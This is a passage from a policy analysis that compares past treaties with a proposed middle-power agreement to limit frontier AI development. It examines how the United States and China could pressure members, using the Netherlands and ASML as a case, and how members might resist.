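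Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the treaty, says the conference did influence nuclear powers. Around the time it met, Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear-test veterans, and France extended compensation to victims of its tests. Timing alone does not show that the conference caused either decision. Even if it did, helping past victims is a much smaller step for a government than giving up its weapons.

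The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, required much less of nuclear powers and did bind them. It bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and all 33 states in the region have joined. Two protocols apply to outsiders. Under the first, countries with territories in the region, such as France and the Netherlands, keep those territories free of nuclear weapons. Under the second, nuclear powers promise to respect the ban and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France had all ratified the second protocol by 1979.

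The nuclear powers gave up little by making this promise. None relied on being able to attack Latin America with nuclear weapons, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 each superpower had reason to keep the other's missiles out of the region. Some attached conditions to the promise. The United States, for example, said that a member would break its treaty obligations if it attacked with a nuclear power's help.

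The arrangement came under strain during the Falklands War of 1982, when some British ships sailed south with nuclear depth charges on board. Britain admitted this in 2003 and said the weapons had never entered waters where the treaty forbade them, which Argentina had no way to check during the war.

Under Tlatelolco's unusual entry rule, the treaty would take full effect only when every state in the region had joined and the outside powers had ratified the protocols, but any member could waive these conditions for itself. Most did, so the treaty took effect among them in 1969. Brazil ratified without a waiver and was not bound until 1994, after it and Argentina had begun inspecting each other through ABACC. An AI agreement could use the same rule to let cautious governments ratify early without holding back the others.

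### A court that can reach outsiders

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has tried people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity since 2002. More than 120 countries are members, but the United States, Russia and China are not. The court can try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed in a member's territory, so an American soldier could face charges over conduct in Afghanistan, which had joined.

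The United States asked governments to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. More than 100 did, including dozens of the court's members. In some cases Washington cut military aid to members that refused. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), Judith Kelley found that governments that valued the court and the rule of law were more likely to refuse, even when refusing could hurt them. These refusals are better evidence of commitment than the original signatures, which required no sacrifice.

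American sanctions have put more direct pressure on the court. The first Trump administration sanctioned two court officials in 2020 over the Afghan investigation, and Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021. Later that year the court's prosecutor set aside the part of the investigation that concerned American forces, citing limited resources. It is unclear how much the earlier pressure influenced that decision. After the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, the second Trump administration sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors during 2025. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said that American companies had closed his accounts.

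States outside the International Criminal Court have still used it against others. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China all voted in the UN Security Council to refer the situation in Libya to the court. But Russia has not surrendered Vladimir Putin, for whom the court issued an arrest warrant over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024.

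The court may have had more influence on its members' conduct in wars. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found that member governments were less likely to kill civilians deliberately. They tried to account for other differences between members and outsiders, but part of the result may still be due to governments that were already less likely to kill civilians being more willing to join.

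### Kyoto without the United States

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent, refused to ratify it in 2001. The remaining countries had 64 per cent, but only about 47 per cent without Russia, so the protocol could not enter into force unless Russia ratified it.

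Russia could therefore block the Kyoto Protocol. The European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization in May 2004, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. Russia's target required no cuts because its industry had collapsed since 1990. India could have similar leverage under the middle-power plan's population threshold.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above that level. In December 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving. Its environment minister said that meeting the target would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars and that a treaty without limits on the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before final compliance was assessed, and Canada faced no penalty.

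*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, estimates the Kyoto Protocol's effect by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto targets. Governments that like treaties tend to join both, and the court has no obvious effect on emissions. This helps to separate the protocol's influence from a country's existing plans to pollute less, unless voters who favour treaties also favour cleaner energy.

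Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that Kyoto reduced emissions inside countries with targets by about 7 per cent. It did not reduce the emissions from producing what those countries consumed, because they imported more of it. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared several countries with targets to weighted combinations of countries without them and found little evidence of any reduction. China had joined Kyoto without a target, and its emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012.

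### Trade agreements that went ahead

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016, and the United States withdrew in January 2017. The original treaty could not take effect without it, because the countries that ratified had to account for 85 per cent of the group's combined GDP and the United States alone accounted for about 60 per cent. The other eleven wrote a new agreement that required only six ratifications. They suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and the agreement took effect in December 2018. Britain has since joined, and China has applied to join.

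The members could gain from trading with one another even without the largest market. Before the new agreement took effect, Peter Petri and colleagues (2017) used a model to estimate that it would raise world income by $147 billion a year by 2030, compared with $492 billion if the United States had stayed. The smaller gain was still worth having, at about 30 per cent of the original forecast.

Soon after the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) took effect, Japan began cutting its 38.5 per cent tariff on beef from members, while American exporters still paid the full rate. In 2019 the United States negotiated a separate deal with Japan that gave its beef the same treatment. The CPTPP had influenced an outsider's policy without making it join. The deal also showed that one member can give an outsider the agreement's benefits separately, which reduces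 the outsider's reason to accept the agreement's rules.

The interim arrangement for settling WTO appeals by arbitration is a smaller success. The European Union, China, Canada and others set it up in 2020 because the United States was blocking new judges for the Appellate Body. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled for the European Union in a dispute with China over Chinese court orders on patents. China had accepted the arrangement because it wanted to win binding rulings too. The United States still refuses to let the Appellate Body resume work.

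### How AI compares

| Agreement | Do members have what it restricts? | What outsiders need from members | What outsiders gain by refusing | How the harm arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Yes, millions of mines | Very little | A useful but replaceable weapon | Gradually, where the mines are |
| Nuclear prohibition | No | Very little | Their nuclear deterrents | Suddenly and on a huge scale |
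| Tlatelolco | No, but some might have built it | A region free of rivals' weapons | Little | Suddenly and on a huge scale |
| ICC | They control their own territory and suspects | Sometimes a court to use against others | Protection for their own officials | Often before the court can act |
| Kyoto | Yes, but the largest emitters had no limits | Little | Cheaper energy and industry | Over decades |
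| Trans-Pacific | Yes, their own trade barriers | Access to members' markets | Freedom to set their own tariffs | Lost sales build up over years |
| Interim appeals | Yes, their own right to block rulings | Little | Freedom to escape final rulings | Slowly, case by case |
| Middle-power AI limit | Very little of it | Lithography, memory chips and markets | Possibly a decisive lead | Unknown, perhaps suddenly |

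None of these agreements made one of the largest powers give up something it valued highly at the time. Members of an AI agreement would have more to withhold than members of the Ottawa treaty had, but they would also be asking for much more.

The landmine ban is the most encouraging example of how members themselves behaved, but its benefits are local. Croatia finished clearing its known minefields in March 2026, and its farmers are safer whatever Russia does. By contrast, Canada could stop all frontier AI training and still be harmed by an accident in an American laboratory. Armies that gave up mines could also use other weapons, but frontier AI has no substitute yet.

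The nuclear prohibition treaty is the closest to an AI agreement in what it would require of outsiders, and it has achieved the least. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because nuclear powers already have weapons that they believe keep them safe, while nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. The treaty's members also supply nothing that a nuclear arsenal depends on, whereas chipmakers depend on Dutch and Japanese equipment.

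An AI agreement could follow Tlatelolco and include a protocol in which the United States and China promised not to use AI-run cyberattacks against members' hospitals and power grids. The two countries would give up much less than under a training cap, so they might sign. But members would find it far harder to trace a cyberattack than to check a missile site, and a promise about deliberate attacks would not prevent an accident.

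The ICC shows that members can apply rules on their own territory to the citizens and companies of non-members, as Norway could with an American-owned data centre on its soil. However, the court usually acts after a crime, which would be too late if a disaster left no survivors. The trade agreements worked partly because members benefited immediately. An agreement to limit AI could not attract members this way, because they would first have to give something up.

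Kyoto's problem with imports would probably be worse for AI. Moving a steel mill abroad takes years, but a developer can move a training run to Texas as soon as it finds available chips there. Climate change was also slow enough for governments to try again with the Paris Agreement in 2015, 18 years after Kyoto. If AI development continues at its current pace, governments may not have 18 years to correct a first agreement that leaves out the main developers.

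## How the United States and China can pull members away, and whether members can move them

In April 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A week before they met in October to adopt it formally, the United States threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained instead of voting with the rest of the EU. The threats probably don't explain every changed vote, since Saudi Arabia was also lobbying for a delay and some governments had doubts of their own. But a superpower could threaten supporters of an AI agreement in the same way, and it would not have to win over every member.

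### The price of breaking up a group

In the earlier example of 20 identical states, members penalise outsiders and outsiders retaliate. Once all 20 have joined, a state that left would be 2.25 worse off. A superpower outside the group could therefore persuade a member to leave by offering slightly more than that. The next state would need a smaller offer, because it would face one fewer member's penalties if it left and one more outsider's retaliation if it stayed.

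| Members remaining | Offer needed to make one more leave |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.25 |
| 19 | 1.75 |
| 18 | 1.25 |
| 17 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.25 |
| 15 | None |

After five departures, the remaining members start leaving without any offer. The superpower has spent little more than 6.25 to break up an agreement that was worth 330 to its members. A threat works as well as an offer and costs less, because the superpower doesn't have to impose a threatened tariff if the member gives in.

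In practice, some members contribute more leverage than others, which can make it even easier for a superpower to weaken the group. If the group's leverage depends on Dutch lithography, the superpower may need to win over only the Netherlands.

### Tariffs, chips, models and protection

Canada has already given up a policy under this kind of pressure. It had passed a 3 per cent tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Donald Trump broke off trade talks three days earlier, and Canada dropped the tax the night before the deadline. That August, Trump threatened countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies with new tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American chips.

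Chip exports can also divide allies. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips almost freely while capping sales to most other countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18, and Poland was excluded even though its government was one of the most pro-American in Europe. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before companies had to comply, but a future government could use a similar list to reward states that stayed out of an agreement. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, as Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. The United States can therefore influence who uses a data centre in Singapore or Norway as well as who buys its chips.

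Restricting access to AI models is a newer way to put pressure on states. In 2026 Washington reportedly withheld some models from British evaluators and barred foreign nationals from using others. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few bodies outside the companies with real experience of testing frontier models, but it would be much less useful to an agreement if it could no longer test the newest ones. A state whose hospitals relied on American models would be more vulnerable. But the threat weakens each time Washington carries it out, because governments that have already lost access have less to lose by joining.

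U.S. protection matters most to states near Russia or China. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to accept peace talks. Nobody has made intelligence sharing or troop deployments depend on a country's position on AI regulation, but Japan or Estonia would have to consider that possibility before signing an agreement that the United States strongly opposed.

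### The American club

The United States also launched its own group for AI supply chains, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure everything from minerals to data centres and reduce dependence on China. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 countries and the EU as members that June. At the same time, nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration committing them to policies that favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

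On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. In the text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree that they should jointly protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and coordinate against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions". They also plan working groups, one of which will discuss "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The declaration does not commit them to any law.

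Three of the nine partners, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Call for Control. Britain and Japan had taken part in the Paris meeting six days earlier. The Dutch government lists both as signatories to the Paris Declaration, but the next day the news site Arab48 named only six governments, and neither Britain nor Japan was among them. The table covers the governments with the most at stake and uses the Finnish president's original list of signatories for the Call for Control.

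| Government | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Pax Silica, June 2026 | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, Japan | No | On the Dutch government's list, but not in early reports | Yes | Yes |
| Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany, Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No | No |
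| India, South Korea | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The overlap may be larger, because 26 countries had backed the Call by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

Joining Pax Silica has not stopped countries from calling for AI safety. Norway joined in May, hoping to strengthen its economy and security, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Four months later, it launched the Call with Finland. A country can easily belong to both while neither requires much. The commitments would conflict if Japan and South Korea had to stop selling chemicals and memory to American chipmakers, since both have just promised to work with the United States against supply chain disruptions. Pax Silica's policy working group may also produce something before anyone proposes a binding limit. Participants at its founders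 retreat discussed what the working groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

### The Chinese organisation

In July 2026, 29 states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and wanted to base in Shanghai. China presents it as open to all and especially useful to developing countries. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "forming exclusive groupings", Tseng reported.

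The Chinese organisation could hurt a middle-power agreement without opposing it. The agreement needs large developing countries to meet its population threshold, and those countries want computing power, training and cheap models. If they can get these through the organisation in Shanghai without accepting a cap, the agreement's founders will have to offer them more. China can also supply capable models that anyone may download, and most middle powers cannot.

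Membership in China's organisation might still help the agreement, because a government that belongs to both could press China from inside to report serious incidents or accept outside testing. It would be better placed to do this than Washington's allies, whose criticism Beijing can dismiss as part of the rivalry.

### What the Netherlands would have to weigh

The Netherlands is in Pax Silica and signed both safety declarations. Because ASML is Dutch, the country is hard to replace in any attempt to restrict chips. The United States and China have both already pressured the Netherlands over chips.

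The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. It joined on 23 June 2026, the same week its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict ASML's business in China (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). Sjoerdsma said membership would strengthen the Dutch trading position and hinted at more AI funding and jobs, according to Computable's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica* (2026). IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) suggested that the chip-equipment maker ASM International and PhotonDelta, which promotes light-based chips, could also gain from working more closely with American and Asian partners.

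Joining did not get rid of the bill. In November, the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A spokeswoman for one of the bill's main sponsors expected Congress to include it in the annual defence act (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Early in December, Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own direct appeal (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*). White House goodwill may be of limited use here, because much of the pressure comes from Congress.

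China has used pressure too. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the company was moving technology and production out of Europe. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, and carmakers soon warned they would have to stop production. The Netherlands suspended the order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it, when supplies had begun to recover.

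If other middle powers now asked the Netherlands to join an agreement, what it stood to lose would depend on the obligations. It has no leading frontier developer, so a training cap would require little of it at home. Testing and registering data centres would require more, but mostly staff. A halt to lithography sales would threaten most of ASML's revenue. Even a halt that applied only to China would cover the roughly 20 per cent of sales that the company expects to make there in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, by Zhang's figures.

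In return, the Netherlands would gain Japan and Germany as allies. Japan also makes equipment that the MATCH Act covers, and Germany supplies parts that ASML cannot do without. If Washington tried to enforce its rules against one of the three countries, all of them could refuse to cooperate. The Dutch government would also have more say over when ASML's machines are withheld, a decision that Congress may now make for it.

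Staying out would preserve ASML's remaining sales and spare the Netherlands a quarrel with Washington. Kenya could stay out and still benefit from other states' pressure on outsiders. The Netherlands would probably benefit much less, because that pressure would be weak without ASML and the other states might not go ahead. It would also still face the MATCH Act alone.

Joining and then leaving under pressure looks like the worst course for the Netherlands. ASML would have lost orders, and its customers would have started looking for other suppliers. The government would forfeit any deposit and lose the other members' trust, and Washington and Beijing would learn that it gives in to pressure. A cynical argument for this course is that joining would give the Netherlands something to trade. Washington has no reason to offer the Netherlands anything for leaving a coalition that doesn't exist.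 Once the coalition depended on ASML, a Dutch exit would be very valuable to Washington, and the government might get the MATCH Act dropped in exchange. The other founders should expect this temptation.

For now, the Dutch government's best choice is probably to join an agreement on testing and monitoring, and to accept export restrictions only if Germany, Japan and South Korea take on comparable losses at the same time. The government is also investing in European alternatives. On 3 December, Jetten and Emmanuel Macron announced industrial projects in which ASML and Mistral would develop European computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The projects would make the Netherlands less dependent on American AI but give it more to lose from a cap.

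### Sharing the losses

Members can try to outbid a superpower. In the example of 20 states, when the first state leaves, each of the other 19 loses 1.25, of which 1 is the lost benefit of restraint and 0.25 is extra retaliation. Together they lose 23.75, so they could pay the wavering state far more than the 2.25 that the superpower needs to offer and still be better off than if it left. Each would prefer the others to pay, so they would have to set up a fund in advance.

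The rich democracies in the earlier table could afford to compensate ASML for lost lithography sales. Replacing its Chinese revenue of roughly 9 billion euros a year would take about 0.02 per cent of their combined GDP, and replacing all of its revenue would take about 0.1 per cent. The total cost of a broad halt would be several times higher, because Korean memory makers and Japanese chemical companies would also need help, and American tariffs would hurt industries unrelated to chips.

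Lithuania received some help of this kind. In 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and China blocked most imports from Lithuania. Taiwan then announced a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit for joint projects. Lithuania kept the office open, but only about 1 per cent of its exports had gone to China, and a Dutch or Korean government would be much harder to compensate.

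### Answering pressure together

The pressure on Lithuania helped persuade the EU to adopt its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when an outside country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts or restrictions on intellectual property. The EU could therefore act against American cloud and AI companies, which tariffs on goods would barely affect.

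The European Commission, the EU's executive, first investigates, normally for up to four months. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. A decision needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a superpower cannot block it by winning over one small country. The EU then tries to negotiate before it retaliates. An American president can announce a tariff in an afternoon, but the EU's whole process could easily last longer than six months.

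The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument may still deter economic threats. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Norway and Finland, unless they accepted an American purchase of Greenland. European leaders prepared retaliatory tariffs, and some called for using the instrument for the first time. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO. Financial markets had also fallen sharply, so the European response may not have been decisive. But the eight governments stuck together, and none changed its position on Greenland.

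Middle powers outside the EU, such as Canada, Japan and Norway, don't have the same protection, so an AI agreement would need its own promise to treat pressure on one member as pressure on all. EU sanctions on foreign policy grounds also need the agreement of all 27 member governments rather than a majority, so a superpower would need only one friendly government to keep the EU out of the embargo in the middle-power plan.

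### Penalties and modest beginnings

The heavy penalties suggested in the middle-power plan for members that give in would make them harder to buy off. In the example, a forfeited deposit of 3 would raise the price of the first departure from 2.25 to 5.25. A superpower would have to buy off 11 members before the rest left on their own, and its total cost would rise from 6.25 to just over 30.

Penalties may not keep a member in the agreement if the United States threatens it with a larger loss than the other members can impose. They would also fall on a government that had little choice, and its voters might reasonably blame the coalition for punishing them a second time. EU law forbids trade barriers inside the single market, so Germany, for example, could not put tariffs on Dutch imports because the Dutch had left an AI agreement. Losing a deposit or access to shared computing power is therefore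 a better penalty than a tariff. A fund that helps members resist pressure is likely to keep more of them in than the threat of punishment alone.

Founders could also reduce the risk of a dispute with Washington by starting with modest obligations on members' own governments. Canada's experience suggests that even a small tax can provoke Washington if it falls mainly on American companies. Member governments could register data centres, share incident reports and agree on how to measure training runs without demanding anything new from American companies such as Google. They could add rules for foreign companies later, once they had a compensation fund and a joint response to coercion.

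If the agreement starts modestly, a superpower has little reason to undermine it, but members also have little to threaten the superpower with. A first stage that lasted five years might produce excellent test methods without affecting who builds superintelligence. Agreeing on a date for the next stage would help, though a superpower might wait until then to apply pressure.

### Whether a growing group would bring the superpowers in

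Supporters of the middle-power plan expect outsiders to lose more as the group grows, until one superpower joins to isolate the other. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has put forward a gentler version. In a Politico interview reported by enikos.gr, he said he hopes the Call will draw in more countries and believes guardrails would serve both American and Chinese interests. He would like a new agency within the UN system but would leave open whether it belongs to the UN, so that nobody rejects it for that reason.

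The stronger version can be put as a calculation. Let $W$ be what a superpower expects to gain from winning the race, $p$ its chance of winning, $L$ its loss in a disaster and $q$ the chance of a disaster. If accepting the limits is worth zero, it joins only when the loss $E$ that the coalition can impose satisfies

$$E > pW - qL.$$

Suppose $W$ and $L$ are both 100, $q$ is 0.1, and the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning and its rival 30 per cent. The coalition must impose a loss of 60 to bring in the leader but only 20 to bring in the rival. So the country that is behind, probably China, should join first.

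If China joined the coalition, the leader might become harder to move. With its rival out of the race, the leader's chance of winning would rise to 100 per cent, and the loss needed to move it would rise from 60 to 90. China's market and factories would increase the pressure the coalition could apply, but the coalition would need 50 per cent more.

The answer changes if the leader races mainly out of fear. A government that wants superintelligence only to prevent its rival from getting there first has little reason to continue once inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped. The plan's prediction depends on the leader's motives, and American officials have expressed both fear and a desire to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions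 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said in September that the United States was "leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The coalition's leverage would also depend on timing. On the earlier figures, a halt to lithography would have almost no effect on the world's computing power for six months, but a very large effect after three years. China might replace some of the older machines within two to five years. The coalition would therefore have its greatest leverage for only a few years, starting perhaps a year after it acted. A superpower that expected to build superintelligence before that period began would have no reason to give in.

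### Whether pressure would speed up the race

A developer threatened with a halt to chip deliveries could respond by speeding up, buying what chips were available and putting more of its existing ones into training while its lead was greatest. Its government would also have a better argument for subsidising domestic factories. Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes a similar argument against the MATCH Act, saying it would speed up Chinese work on competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but stockpiling by Chinese memory makers gives the argument some support.

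If members cut off China but not the United States, they would increase the American lead, and China might conclude that they had taken sides. Cutting off both would avoid this but would require American allies to confront Washington. Restrictions that grow slowly and stop as soon as a superpower accepts inspections would give it less reason to rush than a sudden embargo would, but also more time to stockpile.

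Middle powers have so far used invitations. Bessent took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, from which the Paris Declaration came, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The United States did not sign. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen later that month, Trump said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

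### What Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves

The superpowers might also respond by dealing with each other directly, and they have started to do so, with no sign that middle powers pushed them to. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September 2026, three days after the Call appeared. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News reported that Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

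The channel was still not working in mid-November. Officials had mostly contacted one another directly, according to VOA (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would use it to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But VOA reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement. The two governments have not explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and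 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions but, like the earlier agreement, calls for something the two countries' generals probably want anyway. It does not limit the models either country may build. Bessent said competition would continue and the United States would keep its restrictions on chips. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

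A bilateral deal with real limits would be acceptable for countries worried about losing control of AI. It could begin the halt that Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead. Middle powers would be safer but would have little say over the rules. A deal that only managed the rivalry could be worse for them. The two countries might agree to warn each other of accidents, keep advanced AI away from everyone else and continue to race.

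Middle powers could make a serious deal easier by building what it would need in advance. In 1976, long before the superpowers agreed to a complete test ban, governments followed a Swedish initiative and set up a group of scientific experts in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests from seismic waves. The group tested an international monitoring network over the next two decades, and negotiators used its work for the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. Less technical efforts in the same period did worse. In 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet tests. The Soviet Union had already paused its testing, but it resumed in 1987 after the Reagan administration refused to stop American tests.
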